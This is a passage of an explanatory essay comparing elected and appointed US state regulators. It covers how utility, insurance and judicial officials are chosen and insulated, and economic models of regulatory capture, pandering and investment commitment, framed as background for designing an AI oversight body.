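# Elected and Appointed Regulators, and How to Choose an AI Oversight Body

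## How regulators are chosen and what they are protected from

In the United States, state governments do much of the regulating that affects daily life, and they choose their regulators in different ways. Voters in some states elect the officials who set electricity prices or supervise insurance companies, but in most states the governor appoints them. Economists and political scientists have used this variation to study whether elected regulators, whom voters choose directly for the post, treat industry and consumers differently from appointed regulators, whom a governor, president, legislature or board names. The answer is relevant to any new regulator, including the bodies Congress is considering for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

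### Utility commissions, insurance commissioners and high courts

A public utility commission, which some states call a public service commission, sets the prices that private electricity, gas and similar companies may charge and the profits they may earn. Most of these companies are monopolies, so no competitor holds their prices down. Byrnett and Shea, in *Engagement between Public Utility Commissions and State Legislatures*, trace the commissions to the early 1900s, when legislatures set them up to deal with railroads and trolleys. Today they have three to seven members and work partly like courts. In a contested case, the commissioners must decide on the evidence the parties present, under strict limits on private conversations with anyone who might become a party. The loser can appeal, typically to the state supreme court.

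The commission sets prices in a proceeding called a rate case. The utility reports its costs, and the commission decides which are reasonable and how much profit shareholders may earn, then bases prices on the total. For example, a hypothetical utility has running costs of $300 million a year and $1 billion invested in plants and wires. Lenders supplied half of the investment at 5 percent interest, which costs $25 million a year, and shareholders supplied the other half. If the commission allows shareholders a 10 percent return, that adds $50 million. Leaving taxes aside, the utility may collect $375 million a year, which is 15 cents per kilowatt-hour if it sells 2.5 billion kilowatt-hours.

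Commissions argue over fractions of a percentage point in the return a utility may earn. In March 2026, California's commission cut the return allowed to one electric company, Liberty Utilities, from 10 to 9.75 percent (S&P Global 2026). The same cut would save the invented utility's customers $1.25 million a year, or a twentieth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. Commissions also rule on whether utilities can build power plants, where the sums can be larger. If the invented utility built another plant for $200 million, financed on the original terms, its customers would pay an extra $15 million a year in interest and profit alone.

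A state's insurance regulator is usually a single official, the commissioner, who licenses insurers, reviews many of the premiums they charge, checks that they hold enough money to pay claims, and takes control when one fails. Many commissioners have other jobs too. According to NAIC's *Organization of State Insurance Departments* (2025), a chart from the association of state insurance regulators, Georgia's commissioner also runs fire safety, and Montana's is the elected state auditor, who also regulates securities and sits on the land board.

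State high courts are useful to compare with regulators because states choose their judges in many different ways, and because the judges leave a written record that researchers can grade. These courts also have the last word on state law, so their rulings can have broad effects. The Kansas Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the state constitution protects abortion rights, and over about twenty years it has forced the legislature to spend more on public schools, according to AP's *Kansas voters reject a proposal seeking to remake the state's top court* (2026).

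### The methods, and how many states use each

An election is partisan if the ballot shows each candidate's party and nonpartisan otherwise. All elections for utility commissions are partisan, according to The Chisholm Legacy Project's *Who Holds the Power* (2022). A governor may instead appoint the official, often subject to a state senate vote. In South Carolina and Virginia, the legislature chooses both the utility commissioners and the high court.

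Under merit selection, a nominating commission screens candidates and draws up a shortlist, and the governor appoints from it. Judges chosen this way often face a retention election some years later, where they have no opponent and voters decide only whether to keep them. Missouri adopted this combination for its courts in 1940, and Ballotpedia's *Judicial selection in the states* reports that more than thirty states have since followed at some level of their judiciary. Shortlisting has also spread to utility commissions. Platte Institute's *Research Note* counts six states where a nominating body screens candidates, and Ohio gives seats on that body to the heads of outside organizations such as the state bar association and the municipal league.

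| Who makes the choice | Utility commissions | Insurance commissioners | High courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 10 states | 11 states | 22 states |
| Legislature | 2 states | none | 2 states |
| Governor or another official or body | 38 states | 39 states | 26 states, 21 of them by merit selection |

Published counts of the states that elect their utility commissioners range from 10 to 15. The current number is ten, according to Ballotpedia's *Nine states are holding public utility commission elections this year* (2026): Alabama, Arizona, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska, North Dakota, Oklahoma and South Dakota. Older sources, such as Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Should Governors or Voters Select Utility Commissioners?* (2020), give eleven because they include New Mexico, where voters decided in November 2020 to stop electing the commission. Its first appointed members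 took office in 2023.

The count of fifteen comes from S&P Global (2021), which follows 54 regulatory bodies for investors and labels fifteen of them as elected "in some fashion". Two of the fifteen are the South Carolina and Virginia commissions, whose members are elected by state legislators. Another is the New Orleans City Council, which regulates the city's utilities. By elimination, a fourth is probably the Texas Railroad Commission, an elected board that oversees gas companies despite its name. Texas's governor appoints the state's main utility commission. Excluding those four bodies leaves eleven states, including New Mexico.

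Voters choose the insurance commissioner in eleven states, which are California, Delaware, Georgia, Kansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, Montana, North Carolina, North Dakota, Oklahoma and Washington. For high courts, Ballotpedia counts eight states with partisan elections and thirteen with nonpartisan ones. It lists Michigan separately because parties nominate the candidates there but the general-election ballot omits party labels. IAALS's *Selection & Retention of State Judges*, a set of charts from a legal research institute, counts Michigan as partisan, for a total of nine. Some sources give 38 because they count every state that holds any kind of election for its top judges, including retention elections for judges whom a governor first appointed.

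In practice, many elected officials first reach office by appointment, to fill a seat that falls vacant mid-term. Brennan Center for Justice's *Judicial Selection* (2015) found that the governor or the court itself filled such seats in all 21 states that then held contested high court elections. The appointee can then run as the incumbent, which helps a good deal. Sitting justices won 583 of 628 races between 2008 and 2025, including retention votes, according to Ballotpedia's *State supreme court elections, 2026*.

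Every sitting member of Alabama's utility commission first got the seat from the governor, according to the Alabama Legislature's *Reported Substitute for HB392* (2026), a bill to abolish the commission's elections. The bill failed. The law that passed instead keeps the elections but has the governor appoint four of seven commissioners to terms starting in January 2027. Voters will not have filled every seat until 2032, Alabama Daily News reported, although Alabama counts as an elected state throughout.

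### Selection, term, removal and money

A state can decide separately how a regulator gets the job, how long the job lasts, who can end it early, and who pays. People often conflate these choices when they argue about elected and appointed regulators.

The method of selection does not determine the length of term. Utility commissioners serve staggered six-year terms in both Idaho, where the governor appoints them, and North Dakota, where voters elect them, according to the Montana Legislature's *Regional Public Service Commission/Public Utility Commission Fast Facts* (2024). Terms are four years in both Montana, which elects its commissioners, and Oregon, which appoints them. Staggering matters as much as length because only some seats open at a time, so no single election or new governor can replace the whole commission at once.

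For-cause removal protection is a legal rule that an official can be removed only for stated reasons, which federal statutes traditionally give as "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Without it, a fixed term may give an official little security. NAIC's chart shows that more than twenty of the 39 appointed insurance commissioners serve at the pleasure of the governor or of some other official or body, who can dismiss them for any reason or none. Elected officials are not clearly safe from the governor either, according to Seifter (2019), *Understanding State Agency Independence*. State constitutions create 497 offices, 210 of them separately elected, but Seifter found almost no provision on how the holders should relate to the governor once in office. Few constitutions settle whether the governor may remove them, and many state courts have reviewed removals deferentially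 or declined to review them.

A commission's independence also depends on who can change its budget. Byrnett and Shea report that in most states the regulated utilities pay for the commission through fees or taxes, while in a handful, such as Connecticut and Montana, legislators set its funding each year. Industry fees carry less risk of corruption than they may seem to, because a company cannot withhold a legally required fee from a commission that displeases it. A legislature that votes on the budget each year can cut it.

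Insulation means rules that make it harder for industry or politicians to reward or punish a regulator for a decision, such as fixed terms, for-cause protection and secure budgets. An agency may have some of these without the others. Datla and Revesz (2013), in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, checked federal agencies for seven such features and found none that every supposedly independent agency shared. They concluded that independence is a matter of degree. Independence also depends on whom the agency needs protection from. According to Gillian Metzger's 2011 review for Jotwell, the legal scholar Rachel Barkow has argued that limits on a president's power of removal do too little against pressure from industry, and that guaranteed funding, expertise requirements and limits on the revolving door (the movement of people between regulatory posts and jobs in the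 regulated industry) deserve more attention.

### What counts as a good regulator

Regulatory capture is regulation that serves the regulated industry at the expense of the public. It is hard to observe directly, because a commission that grants a utility a higher profit may have given in to lobbying or may have judged, correctly, that investors would otherwise not fund repairs to the grid. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many decisions, or for channels of influence such as campaign money and regulators' later jobs in the industry.

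Partisan pressure comes from politicians and parties who reward or punish a regulator for their own advantage. Appointed regulators face it too. S&P Global reported that 28 Pennsylvania state senators told the governor in April 2021 that they would not act on any nominee to the utility commission until he withdrew his climate policies. One seat had already been empty for a year.

Consumer outcomes include the size of customers' bills, how often the power fails, and whether an insurer can pay a claim. Improving one can worsen another, and the effects can appear at different times. For example, a commission can lower bills this year by refusing to pay for maintenance, which may cause blackouts long after the commissioners have left.

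Technical competence is the knowledge and skill to decide complicated questions well. Some states try to ensure it by legally requiring experience in fields such as engineering, finance or economics, though the Platte Institute notes that most of these rules leave room for interpretation. A degree or career in the field is only a proxy for competence, so researchers examine regulators' work directly when they can.

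### Why comparing states is hard

The effect of electing regulators is hard to isolate by comparing bills, or any other outcome, between states that elect them and states that appoint them. Only ten or eleven states elect utility commissioners, and they are not a random sample. Most are in the South or on the Great Plains, and Republicans held the majority on all ten commissions until November 2026, when Democrats won Georgia's by three seats to two (Krugman 2026, *Democrats Win Control of Georgia's Energy Regulator*). A difference in bills might come from elections, but it might equally come from fuel, climate, wages or party. Evidence from insurance is not a fully separate check, because six states (Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi, Montana, North Dakota and Oklahoma) elect both utility and insurance regulators, and anything unusual about those states affects both sets of data.

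Researchers can adjust for the differences they can measure. Following the same state before and after it changes its method is better, because the state's permanent features can't explain a change in outcomes. But researchers can learn the effect of a switch this way only from the few states that make one. In August 2026, for example, Kansas voters rejected a proposal to elect their high court, with 68.7 percent against in unofficial results (Kaut 2026, *Kansas Amendment 1 denied by voters*).

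The Kansas campaign also shows why it is hard to isolate the effect of switching selection methods. Its backers wanted a court that would rule differently on abortion. When people change a selection method because they dislike the decisions it produces, those decisions may have been about to change anyway, or may change because of the political shift that made the reform possible. Seifter found that state legislatures often rewrite the rules on agency independence after control passes from one party to the other. Reforms also tend to change several rules at once. When New Mexico stopped electing its utility commission, it also cut the membership from five to three, added a nominating committee, barred any party from holding all the seats and limited members to two consecutive terms. Any of these changes could help explain a change in New Mexico's electricity bills after 2023.

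## The case for electing regulators

The simplest argument for electing regulators is that officials who need votes will look after voters, but the governors who appoint regulators need votes too. Far more people pay electricity bills than own shares in the utility, so an elected commissioner has good reason to keep bills down. Besley (2002), in *Elected versus Appointed Regulators*, pointed out that a governor facing a majority who want cheap electricity should appoint commissioners who will provide it, and then it would not matter who chose them. Some economists had modelled regulation this way. A serious case for election has to explain why a governor can side with a utility against most of the electorate without being voted out.

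### Stigler and Peltzman on capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain the regulation they live under, and that it works mainly for their benefit. One of his examples was the quota on imported oil, which he thought cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, or roughly $25 each. He expected voters to reject the quota in a "direct and informed vote", but they never get one. Polling everybody on every such question would be very expensive, so voters choose representatives to decide hundreds of questions for them. Few people will study a policy that costs them $25, but the oil companies study it closely and can offer a political party the votes and money it needs. A politician who refused favours to ten large industries would face ten well-funded efforts to elect somebody else, and could not make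 up the loss with votes from the people those favours would have mildly annoyed.

The article became the standard reference for regulatory capture, although Stigler never used the phrase in it, according to Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. An essay in ProMarket for its fiftieth anniversary judged that Stigler had overclaimed. Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman had already softened the theory. In Peltzman (1976), *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, the regulator sets a price to win the largest possible majority. A higher price loses support among consumers, but it raises profits and so gains support from producers. The regulator's best price satisfies

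M<sub>π</sub> × f<sub>p</sub> = −M<sub>p</sub>

where f<sub>p</sub> is the extra profit from a slightly higher price, M<sub>π</sub> is the support gained for each dollar of profit, and −M<sub>p</sub> is the support lost because of the higher price. At the price a monopolist would choose, a further small increase brings no extra profit (f<sub>p</sub> is zero) but still annoys consumers, so the regulator stops short of it. The industry gets everything it wants only if consumers do not react at all.

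Neither theory distinguishes between elected and appointed regulators. Peltzman set the difference aside, reasoning that voters would judge whoever appointed the regulator by the regulator's performance. The case for election depends on rejecting this reasoning. A vote for governor settles many questions at once, including who regulates. This is known as issue bundling. Somebody angry about an electricity bill may still vote for the governor because of schools or taxes. In Peltzman's terms, appointment makes −M<sub>p</sub> smaller, so the price rises.

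### Besley and Coate's model

*Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (Besley and Coate, 2003) turned this idea into a full model. A state has to decide how much to spend on public services and what price a regulated firm may charge. Of the two parties, the left wants more public spending than the right. Most voters in both parties are consumers, who want the price low, but a minority in each are stakeholders in the firm, such as shareholders, who gain if it is high. Each party nominates a candidate, and the winner follows his or her own preferences, so a party chooses its policies by choosing its nominee.

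The model depends on salience, which is how much an issue weighs in a voter's choice. Consumers care more about public spending than about the regulated price, while stakeholders care more about the price.

In a hypothetical electorate of 1,000, 500 voters are on the left and 500 are on the right, and each side includes 50 stakeholders. Every voter would pay $400 a year to have their own side's budget instead of the other's. The price the industry wants would cost each voter $50 a year more than the price consumers want, and the extra $50,000 would go to the 100 stakeholders. Each stakeholder would receive $500 and pay $50 more on their own bill, for a net gain of $450.

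Suppose first that the governor appoints the regulator. The left's candidate for governor favours the industry and the right's favours consumers. The 450 consumers on the left will lose $50 if their candidate wins but $400 if the other one does, so they still vote for the left. The 450 consumers on the right have no reason to switch. The 50 stakeholders on the right switch because doing so gains them $450 and costs them $400. The left wins by 550 to 450, although 900 of the 1,000 voters wanted the lower price.

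The right party can anticipate this and has the same option. The table shows the expected yearly gain to a typical consumer in the left party, compared with getting the right's budget and the low price. Each party has an equal chance of winning a tied election.

| | Right's candidate favours consumers | Right's candidate favours industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Left's candidate favours consumers** | $200 | −$50 |
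| **Left's candidate favours industry** | $350 | $150 |

The left and the right each do better by favouring the industry, whatever the other does. Both parties therefore nominate candidates who favour the industry, and the election is tied again. Their members end up with $150 each, instead of the $200 they could have had if both parties had favoured consumers.

If voters instead choose the regulator in a separate vote, the budget does not depend on the result, so consumers on the left and right have nothing to disagree about. A candidate who favours consumers beats one who favours the industry by 900 votes to 100, so both parties nominate somebody who favours consumers.

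Besley and Coate's two propositions generalise these results. When the governor appoints the regulator, both parties nominate candidates who favour the industry, provided that consumers vote based on public spending, stakeholders vote based on the regulated price, and the stakeholders' votes improve a party's chances enough to outweigh the higher price its members will pay. If those votes don't help enough, the party takes the position its members prefer. When voters elect the regulator, both parties nominate candidates who favour consumers, provided that consumers are a majority of the voters and of each party's members.

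The condition about improving a party's chances can be hard to meet. In the example, 50 votes turned a tie into certain victory, but in a real race they would only shift the odds. Let S be the value a party member puts on the budget, c the amount the industry's price costs that member, and q the probability of winning for a party that favours the industry when its rival does not. Abandoning consumers is worthwhile only if q(S − c) is greater than S/2. With S at $400 and q at 60 percent, c has to be below about $67. The $50 in the example meets this condition, but $100 would not. Appointment is therefore most dangerous when the industry's gain costs each household little. If bills rose so much that they decided governors' races, consumers would get the price they want under either method.

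Research on the US Senate suggests that small, single-issue groups have this kind of influence. *Guns and Votes* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2014) found that senators were more likely to vote pro-gun when they were close to re-election. Only Democrats switched, and only where the pro-gun group among their voters was of intermediate size. *Guns, Environment, and Abortion* (2018) extends the finding to votes on the environment and reproductive rights. A utility will certainly notice whom a governor appoints as utility commissioner, even though the choice attracts less attention than a Senate vote on guns.

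### Money the firm never has to spend

The argument also works if the firm has money to offer instead of votes. Suppose advertising sways some voters, and the firm will fund the campaign of whichever candidate for governor is friendlier to it. If the left nominates somebody who favours consumers and the right does not, the firm funds the right, and the left loses a race it might have won. Both parties know this, so both nominate candidates who favour the firm. The firm then gets the price it wants whoever wins, so the threat to fund a rival changes policy without the firm having to give money to either party.

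This kind of influence is hard to detect. Utilities might donate almost nothing to candidates for governor in a state where they always get their way, so low donations are weak evidence that a governor's appointees are independent.

The firm's stakeholders can also spend money in a separate election for regulator, but they have more voters to persuade. In the example, the higher price is worth $45,000 a year to them. Moving 50 votes would comfortably win an evenly split governor's race, so they could spend up to $900 per vote. In the race for regulator they start 900 to 100 behind and need to move 401 votes, which leaves about $112 per vote. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of elections, because votes may cost less to move in the race for regulator. If few people follow that race, an advertisement may be all that a voter has heard about it.

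### When the assumptions fail

Consumers win 900 to 100 only if they know which candidate is on their side. Suppose none of them know, and they vote for their usual party instead. The 900 consumers split evenly, the 100 stakeholders all back the industry's candidate, and that candidate wins 550 to 450. This is the same result as in the governor's race, so holding a separate election makes no difference.

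A small number of informed consumers can be enough to reverse this result. Peltzman assumed that uninformed voters either stay at home or vote at random, so that their votes cancel out. Informed consumers then only have to outnumber the 100 stakeholders, so 101 of the 900 are enough. But if 60 percent of the uninformed consumers vote for the industry's candidate out of party loyalty, and the rest vote for the opponent, 234 consumers have to be informed. This case is probably more realistic, since elections for utility commissions are partisan.

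Electing more officials also leaves voters less time to learn about each one. Berry and Gersen (2008), in *The Unbundled Executive*, support electing more officials but accept that this limits how many should be elected. Ballots often do not show which candidate is the incumbent, and local ballots commonly list two dozen or more offices. When there are too many officials to follow, voters stop watching, and officials can favour an industry without losing their jobs.

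Besley and Coate also assume that party members care about policy as well as winning. Without this assumption, their argument still holds and the case against appointment becomes stronger. Under appointment, a party that wanted only to win would court the stakeholders however much the higher price cost its own members, as long as consumers kept voting on the budget. Separate elections would still favour consumers, because most voters are consumers.

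Whether most party members are consumers matters more. If the utility's shareholders control both parties, they gain nothing by winning the race for regulator with a candidate who would cut the price, because only the price is at stake. Both parties then nominate candidates who favor the industry, and the 900 consumers have nobody to vote for who would lower it. A party that wanted the post for its own sake might still nominate a candidate who favors consumers, or an outsider who does might win a primary. Without that competition, an industry that controls the nominations can capture an elected commission as easily as an appointed one.

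In the model, the firm cannot reward regulators once they are in office, for example with donations to their next campaign or a job afterwards, and the winner acts on conviction. *Unified versus Divided Political Authority* (Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita, 2017) notes that a model of this kind can show whom voters select but not how the wish for re-election changes what officials do. If the firm can reward regulators later, one who sincerely campaigned for lower prices may not deliver them.

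Berry and Gersen offer a partial answer. In their account, an interest group offers an official some private benefit for a favourable decision, and the official accepts if doing so won't lose them the next election. A governor can favour the utility on electricity and still win voters over with schools and roads, while an elected utility commissioner has nothing else to offer them. But the threat of losing an election deters only officials who want another term, not a commissioner who is about to leave and hopes to work for the utility.

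*Policy Unbundling and Special Interest Politics* (Landa and Le Bihan, 2015) argues that once re-election matters, combining several jobs in one office can even make an official harder to bribe. In its model, voters see only whether a policy succeeded, a policy can succeed only if the official works at it, and an interest group can pay the official to let it fail. Suppose that effort succeeds 30 percent of the time and costs the official the equivalent of $10,000. Staying in office is worth $100,000 to one official responsible for two policies, or $50,000 to each of two officials with one policy each. Working gives an official with one policy an extra 30 percent chance of keeping the job. That chance is worth $15,000, which leaves a gain of $5,000 after the cost of the effort, so a bribe just above $5,000 is enough to make the official let the policy fail.

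An official who is responsible for both policies, and whom voters keep if at least one succeeds, costs more to bribe. Working on the second policy gives the official another chance to stay in office if the first one fails. This raises the chance of staying from 30 to 51 percent, which is worth $21,000, so the bribe has to exceed $11,000.

Landa and Le Bihan get this result when both policies are difficult, but separate offices can do better when one is much harder than the other. They also assume that voters care equally about the two policies, which Besley and Coate deny. If hardly any voters would notice a success on electricity prices, it cannot save a governor who has failed elsewhere, so the insurance is worth little. Besley and Coate's assumption seems closer to the truth for utilities in ordinary years.

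In Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita's model, voters can care more about one task than the other. The more lopsided their concerns, the better separate offices do at directing officials' effort to what voters want, but lopsided concerns also favour a single office for picking capable people. Voters who judge one official on two tasks have more evidence about that person, and when they care mostly about one task, they lose little by being unable to keep one official and dismiss another. The bundling argument is therefore a stronger reason to expect elected regulators to pay attention to consumers than to expect them to be skilled.

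Attention to consumers can also cause problems. Besley and Coate found lower household electricity prices in states that elect their commissioners, but Besley warned that low prices may discourage investment. Once a utility has built a power plant, it cannot undo the investment, so a regulator can win votes by cutting the price below what investors need to recover their money. Investors who expect this will not pay for the next plant.

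### The democratic argument

Some people would favour electing regulators even if it made no difference to bills. A utility commission decides what households must pay a company that most of them cannot leave, and that power is close to a power to tax. If people should choose those who hold power over them, households have a claim to choose the commissioners.

Voters can dismiss an appointed commissioner indirectly by voting out the governor, but they then have to accept the opponent's policies on everything else. Berry and Gersen build their case on this weakness. They imagine the United States electing a separate official for war, education or agriculture, each with sole authority over that field, and argue that such officials would be more accountable than a single president. They put the chance of such a reform at about zero, but point out that state and local governments already divide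 power this way and continue to function.

Berry and Gersen do not want to elect every official, because they worry about the burden on voters and about coordination. Separately elected energy and environmental regulators, for example, might impose conflicting rules on the same power plant, and neither could overrule the other. The benefit of election is also clearest when one official has sole charge of a subject. If a legislature can override the regulator or cut the regulator's budget, voters again have to work out whom to blame.

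The strength of the democratic argument depends on the quality of the elections. Voters choosing between two unfamiliar names give only weak consent, and it is weaker still when the governor has already appointed one of them to the office, as happened with every sitting commissioner in Alabama. Election can also conflict with the court-like part of a commission's work, because a candidate who promises voters lower bills has come close to deciding the case before hearing the evidence. The argument is more persuasive for questions that evidence cannot settle, such as how much more customers should pay for a more reliable grid.

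## The case for appointing experts and shielding them

Evidence can settle many of the questions that come before a utility commission, such as how soon old wooden poles will start to fail. But few voters see that evidence, and an official who needs their votes may do better by confirming what they already believe. Supporters of shielded experts argue that elections encourage pandering, in which officials choose what voters currently favour despite having reason to think it wrong. They also argue that an official under pressure to keep bills down cannot credibly promise investors a return over the decades that a power plant lasts.

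Gersen and Stephenson's *Over-Accountability* describes cases in which fully rational but imperfectly informed citizens reward bad decisions and punish good ones. In those cases, holding officials to account makes them serve the public worse.

### Why officials pander

In *The Politician and the Judge*, Maskin and Tirole (2004) compare officials who face re-election with officials who do not. They call the second group judges, but the label also covers appointed regulators whose decisions hardly affect how long they stay in office. In the model, an official makes one decision before an election and another after it. Each decision is between two options. Voters think one is more likely to be right, while the official knows which one is right. Most officials want what voters would want if they knew the facts, but some want the opposite, perhaps because an interest group will reward them. Voters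 cannot tell which kind an official is.

Suppose a commissioner must either freeze bills or raise them to replace old poles. Voters think there is a 60 percent chance that a freeze is right, and 80 percent of possible commissioners share the voters' aims. The current commissioner has an engineers' report, which voters have not seen, showing that the poles will not last, so the freeze that voters favor is the wrong choice.

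Voters have to judge the commissioner by the decision alone. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 commissioners who all follow their own wishes, 800 share the voters' aims and 200 want the opposite. A freeze is right 60 percent of the time, so 480 of the 800 freeze bills and 320 raise them. The other 200 do the reverse, so 80 freeze bills and 120 raise them. This means 86 percent of those who freeze bills share the voters' aims (480 of 560), compared with 73 percent of those who raise them (320 of 440). Because a replacement has an 80 percent chance of sharing those aims, voters who reason correctly will replace a commissioner who raises bills, even when raising them was right.

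The commissioner can foresee this. Say that making the decision they believe in is worth the equivalent of $50,000 to them. Another term would bring $60,000 in pay and prestige, plus the next decision, worth another $50,000, and they value future benefits at 80 percent of present ones. Raising bills gives them $50,000 and costs them the job. Freezing bills gives them nothing now but $88,000 later, so they put the report in a drawer. In general, an official panders when

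β(G + R) / G > 1

where G is the value of making the preferred decision, R is the value of holding office and β is the discount on the future. Here the ratio is 1.76.

Commissioners who are hostile to voters make the same calculation, so voters can no longer learn from a freeze who is on their side. Maskin and Tirole assume that a few officials always follow their own wishes. Voters conclude that anyone who raises bills is one of those few, and the 73 percent figure still applies.

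The table shows how many of the two decisions are right on average. Nobody faces another election after the second decision, so even a panderer follows their own wishes when making it.

| Who decides | Popular option is right 60% of the time | Popular option is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Voters, by referendum | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| Official who cannot lose the job | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Elected official who panders | 1.40 | 1.70 |
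| Elected official who does not pander | 1.63 | 1.73 |

A pandering official makes the first decision as voters would and the second as a shielded official would, so the result always falls between what voters and shielded officials would achieve and is never the best available. Shielding is the better choice only if officials are more likely than voters to decide correctly. On a familiar question that voters usually get right, it would be better to let them decide directly.

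If officials do not pander, elections work slightly better than shielding because voters can remove some officials whose aims conflict with theirs. Officials are least likely to pander on the gravest questions. If this one decision were worth $100,000 to the commissioner, the $88,000 from staying in office would not change it. Maskin and Tirole therefore assign such grave decisions, including whether to go to war, to elected officials. Their case for shielding applies to technical questions that few officials would give up a career over.

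### Costly information and late results

So far, the commissioner has received the engineers' report without any effort. If finding the right answer takes work, elections also weaken the reason to do it. In the example, a shielded commissioner would accept up to $20,000 worth of trouble to learn the answer, because there is a 40 percent chance that it changes a decision worth $50,000. An elected commissioner would accept less, because acting on the answer could get them voted out. The limit is only about $5,900 even for a commissioner who sees no value in office beyond the next decision and would not pander if the answer took no work to find. Elected officials do have a reason to pay for opinion polls, which measure what is popular but, in the model, provide no information about what is right.

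The timing of results matters even more. If voters are likely to learn before the election whether the decision was right, the official has to please voters who will know more by then. With the numbers above, universal pandering is possible only when voters have less than about a 22 percent chance of finding out in time. Above that, electing the commissioner gives better results than shielding one. Once the chance passes 57 percent, even a commissioner who is hostile to voters may make the right first decision to keep the job. Officials who want office more will pander at chances above 22 percent, but never when the chance exceeds 50 percent.

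The argument for shielding commissioners works best when mistakes take longer to show up than a commissioner's term lasts, which is a demanding condition. Maintenance meets it, because neglected utility poles may take ten years to fail and most commissioners serve four- or six-year terms. The argument fits poorly where mistakes show up within months, as when a billing system overcharges people.

Giving voters faster feedback on decisions is an alternative to shielding the people who make them. Maskin and Tirole point to bodies such as the US General Accounting Office, which publish detailed assessments of what elected officials have done. They suggest that the assessors should not be elected, since they might then pander to voters too.

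Their last reason for shielding officials applies even if voters know exactly what they want. Suppose a commission could save 900 customers $10 a year each by no longer repairing a remote line, but this would cost the 100 customers who depend on the line $200 each. The minority would lose $20,000 in total, more than the $9,000 the majority would gain, but an official who needs a majority of votes would still have reason to stop the repairs.

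### Appointees with careers to think about

The shielded official in Maskin and Tirole's model has nobody to impress. Real appointees often want a good next job or the respect of their profession, and Alesina and Tabellini's *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007) bases its argument on that ambition. In its model, results depend on an official's ability, effort and luck, and outsiders see only the results. A politician needs results good enough to win re-election and gains nothing by doing better, while an appointee wants to look as able as possible and so gains from any improvement.

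Which of them works harder depends on how much ability varies from person to person. Let luck have a standard deviation of 1 and ability a standard deviation of σ, and suppose that politicians value office as much as appointees value a reputation for talent. The reward for a little extra effort is then

- σ² / (σ² + 1) for the appointee, and
- 1 / √(2π(σ² + 1)) for the politician.

On a simple task that most people do about equally well (σ = 0.5), the appointee's reward is 0.20 and the politician's is 0.36. On a hard task, where ability varies widely (σ = 2), the appointee's reward rises to 0.80 and the politician's falls to 0.18. Good results are a clearer sign of talent on the hard task, so they are more valuable to the appointee. The politician's re-election depends mostly on how talented they turn out to be, so extra effort seldom changes the outcome.

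Alesina and Tabellini conclude that appointees suit technical tasks on which ability matters more than effort. Their argument is stronger if fellow professionals can judge difficult work better than voters can. When results depend more on luck, elected and appointed officials both have less incentive to make an effort, which gives no reason to prefer either. The two kinds of official can also share a task. In Britain, for example, politicians set the inflation target and the Bank of England chooses the interest rates to meet it.

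Redistribution is different. Suppose an official has $90 to divide among three voters. A politician needs only two votes, so would give two voters $45 each and the third nothing. If voters don't know whom a rival would favour, each expects $30 on average from the rival. The politician could therefore let the total shrink to $60 and still keep two votes by giving two voters $30 each. An appointee instructed to divide the money equally would treat all three fairly and would have no such excuse to let the total shrink. If nobody can write those instructions, the appointee's division may be arbitrary, and cautious voters may prefer the politician, who must satisfy two of the three.

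Politicians usually control redistribution because they want to use it to win elections, and Alesina and Tabellini think they would refuse to give it up even where voters would be better off if they did. India is a rare exception, with an independent Finance Commission that distributes revenue among the states by fixed criteria. A study by Stuti Khemani found its transfers more consistent with fairness than those of a second commission that includes politicians.

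The other explanation is more favourable to politicians. Alesina and Tabellini (2008) studied officials with several tasks and found that politicians are preferable when the public's wishes may change or when people who lose from a policy need to be compensated. A governor who wants a power line across farmland can offer the county a new road, which a utility commission has no authority to build. Appointees do better when politicians would think only of the short term, or when a vested interest has a lot at stake.

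In utility regulation, estimating how much a company needs to spend on its grid is a technical task, but deciding how to divide the bill between factories and households is redistribution. A legislature could set the principles for dividing the bill and leave the estimates to experts.

### Promises to investors

Besley's warning that low prices may discourage investment provides a second argument for shielding. Suppose the invented utility may build a $200 million plant if its customers pay $15 million a year in interest and profit. The plant would be worth $25 million a year to them after fuel and wages, leaving them $10 million a year better off. Once the plant exists, the company will keep running it as long as the price covers fuel and wages. A commissioner facing an election could then refuse to let the company charge the $15 million, and customers would keep the full $25 million. If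 investors foresee this, they won't fund the plant, and customers will lose the $10 million a year.

Economists call this time inconsistency, because the best policy before the investment is no longer the best one after it. Blackmon and Zeckhauser argue in *Fragile Commitments And The Regulatory Process* that even a regulator loyal only to consumers gains by committing to repay investors. American regulators refused to let utilities recover about $19 billion spent on nuclear plants, many of them begun in the 1970s, and utilities then cancelled many other planned plants. But a number of the plants already built or begun had run far over budget, and demand had grown less than forecast. Refusing to pay for wasteful projects is part of a commission's job, which is one reason a broken promise is hard to identify.

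Shielding removes the electoral pressure to break promises of future profit, but a shielded regulator who cares about this year's bills might still break those promises. In *Price Regulation, Investment and the Commitment Problem*, Levine and Rickman found in a model that a government can encourage investment by delegating to a regulator whose appointment makes such a promise believable. In their simulations, regulators with a wide range of preferences could do this.

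Appointment is only one way to restrain a regulator. Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, studied telephone companies in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that many different regulatory procedures worked as long as something stopped officials from acting arbitrarily. Without that restraint, which sometimes required inflexible rules, long-term investment did not take place. A state with strong courts and a clear law on utilities' returns might therefore be able to elect its commissioners without frightening investors.

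Generosity to investors also has a drawback. Lim and Yurukoglu (2018), in *Dynamic Natural Monopoly Regulation*, found that American utilities invest too little in the local networks that deliver electricity. More conservative political environments allowed higher returns, which eased the problem, but utilities there lost more electricity in delivery. They estimate that conservative regulators reduce the harm from broken promises but increase the harm from lax management.

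### Guerriero's model

*Accountability in Government and Regulatory Policies* (Guerriero 2009) combines the investment problem with Alesina and Tabellini's two kinds of ambition. In the model, a utility knows whether its costs are high or low, and a regulator and then a judge try to find out. If they fail, a low-cost utility can claim to have high costs and keep the difference. Each official's chance of success is their ability multiplied by their effort.

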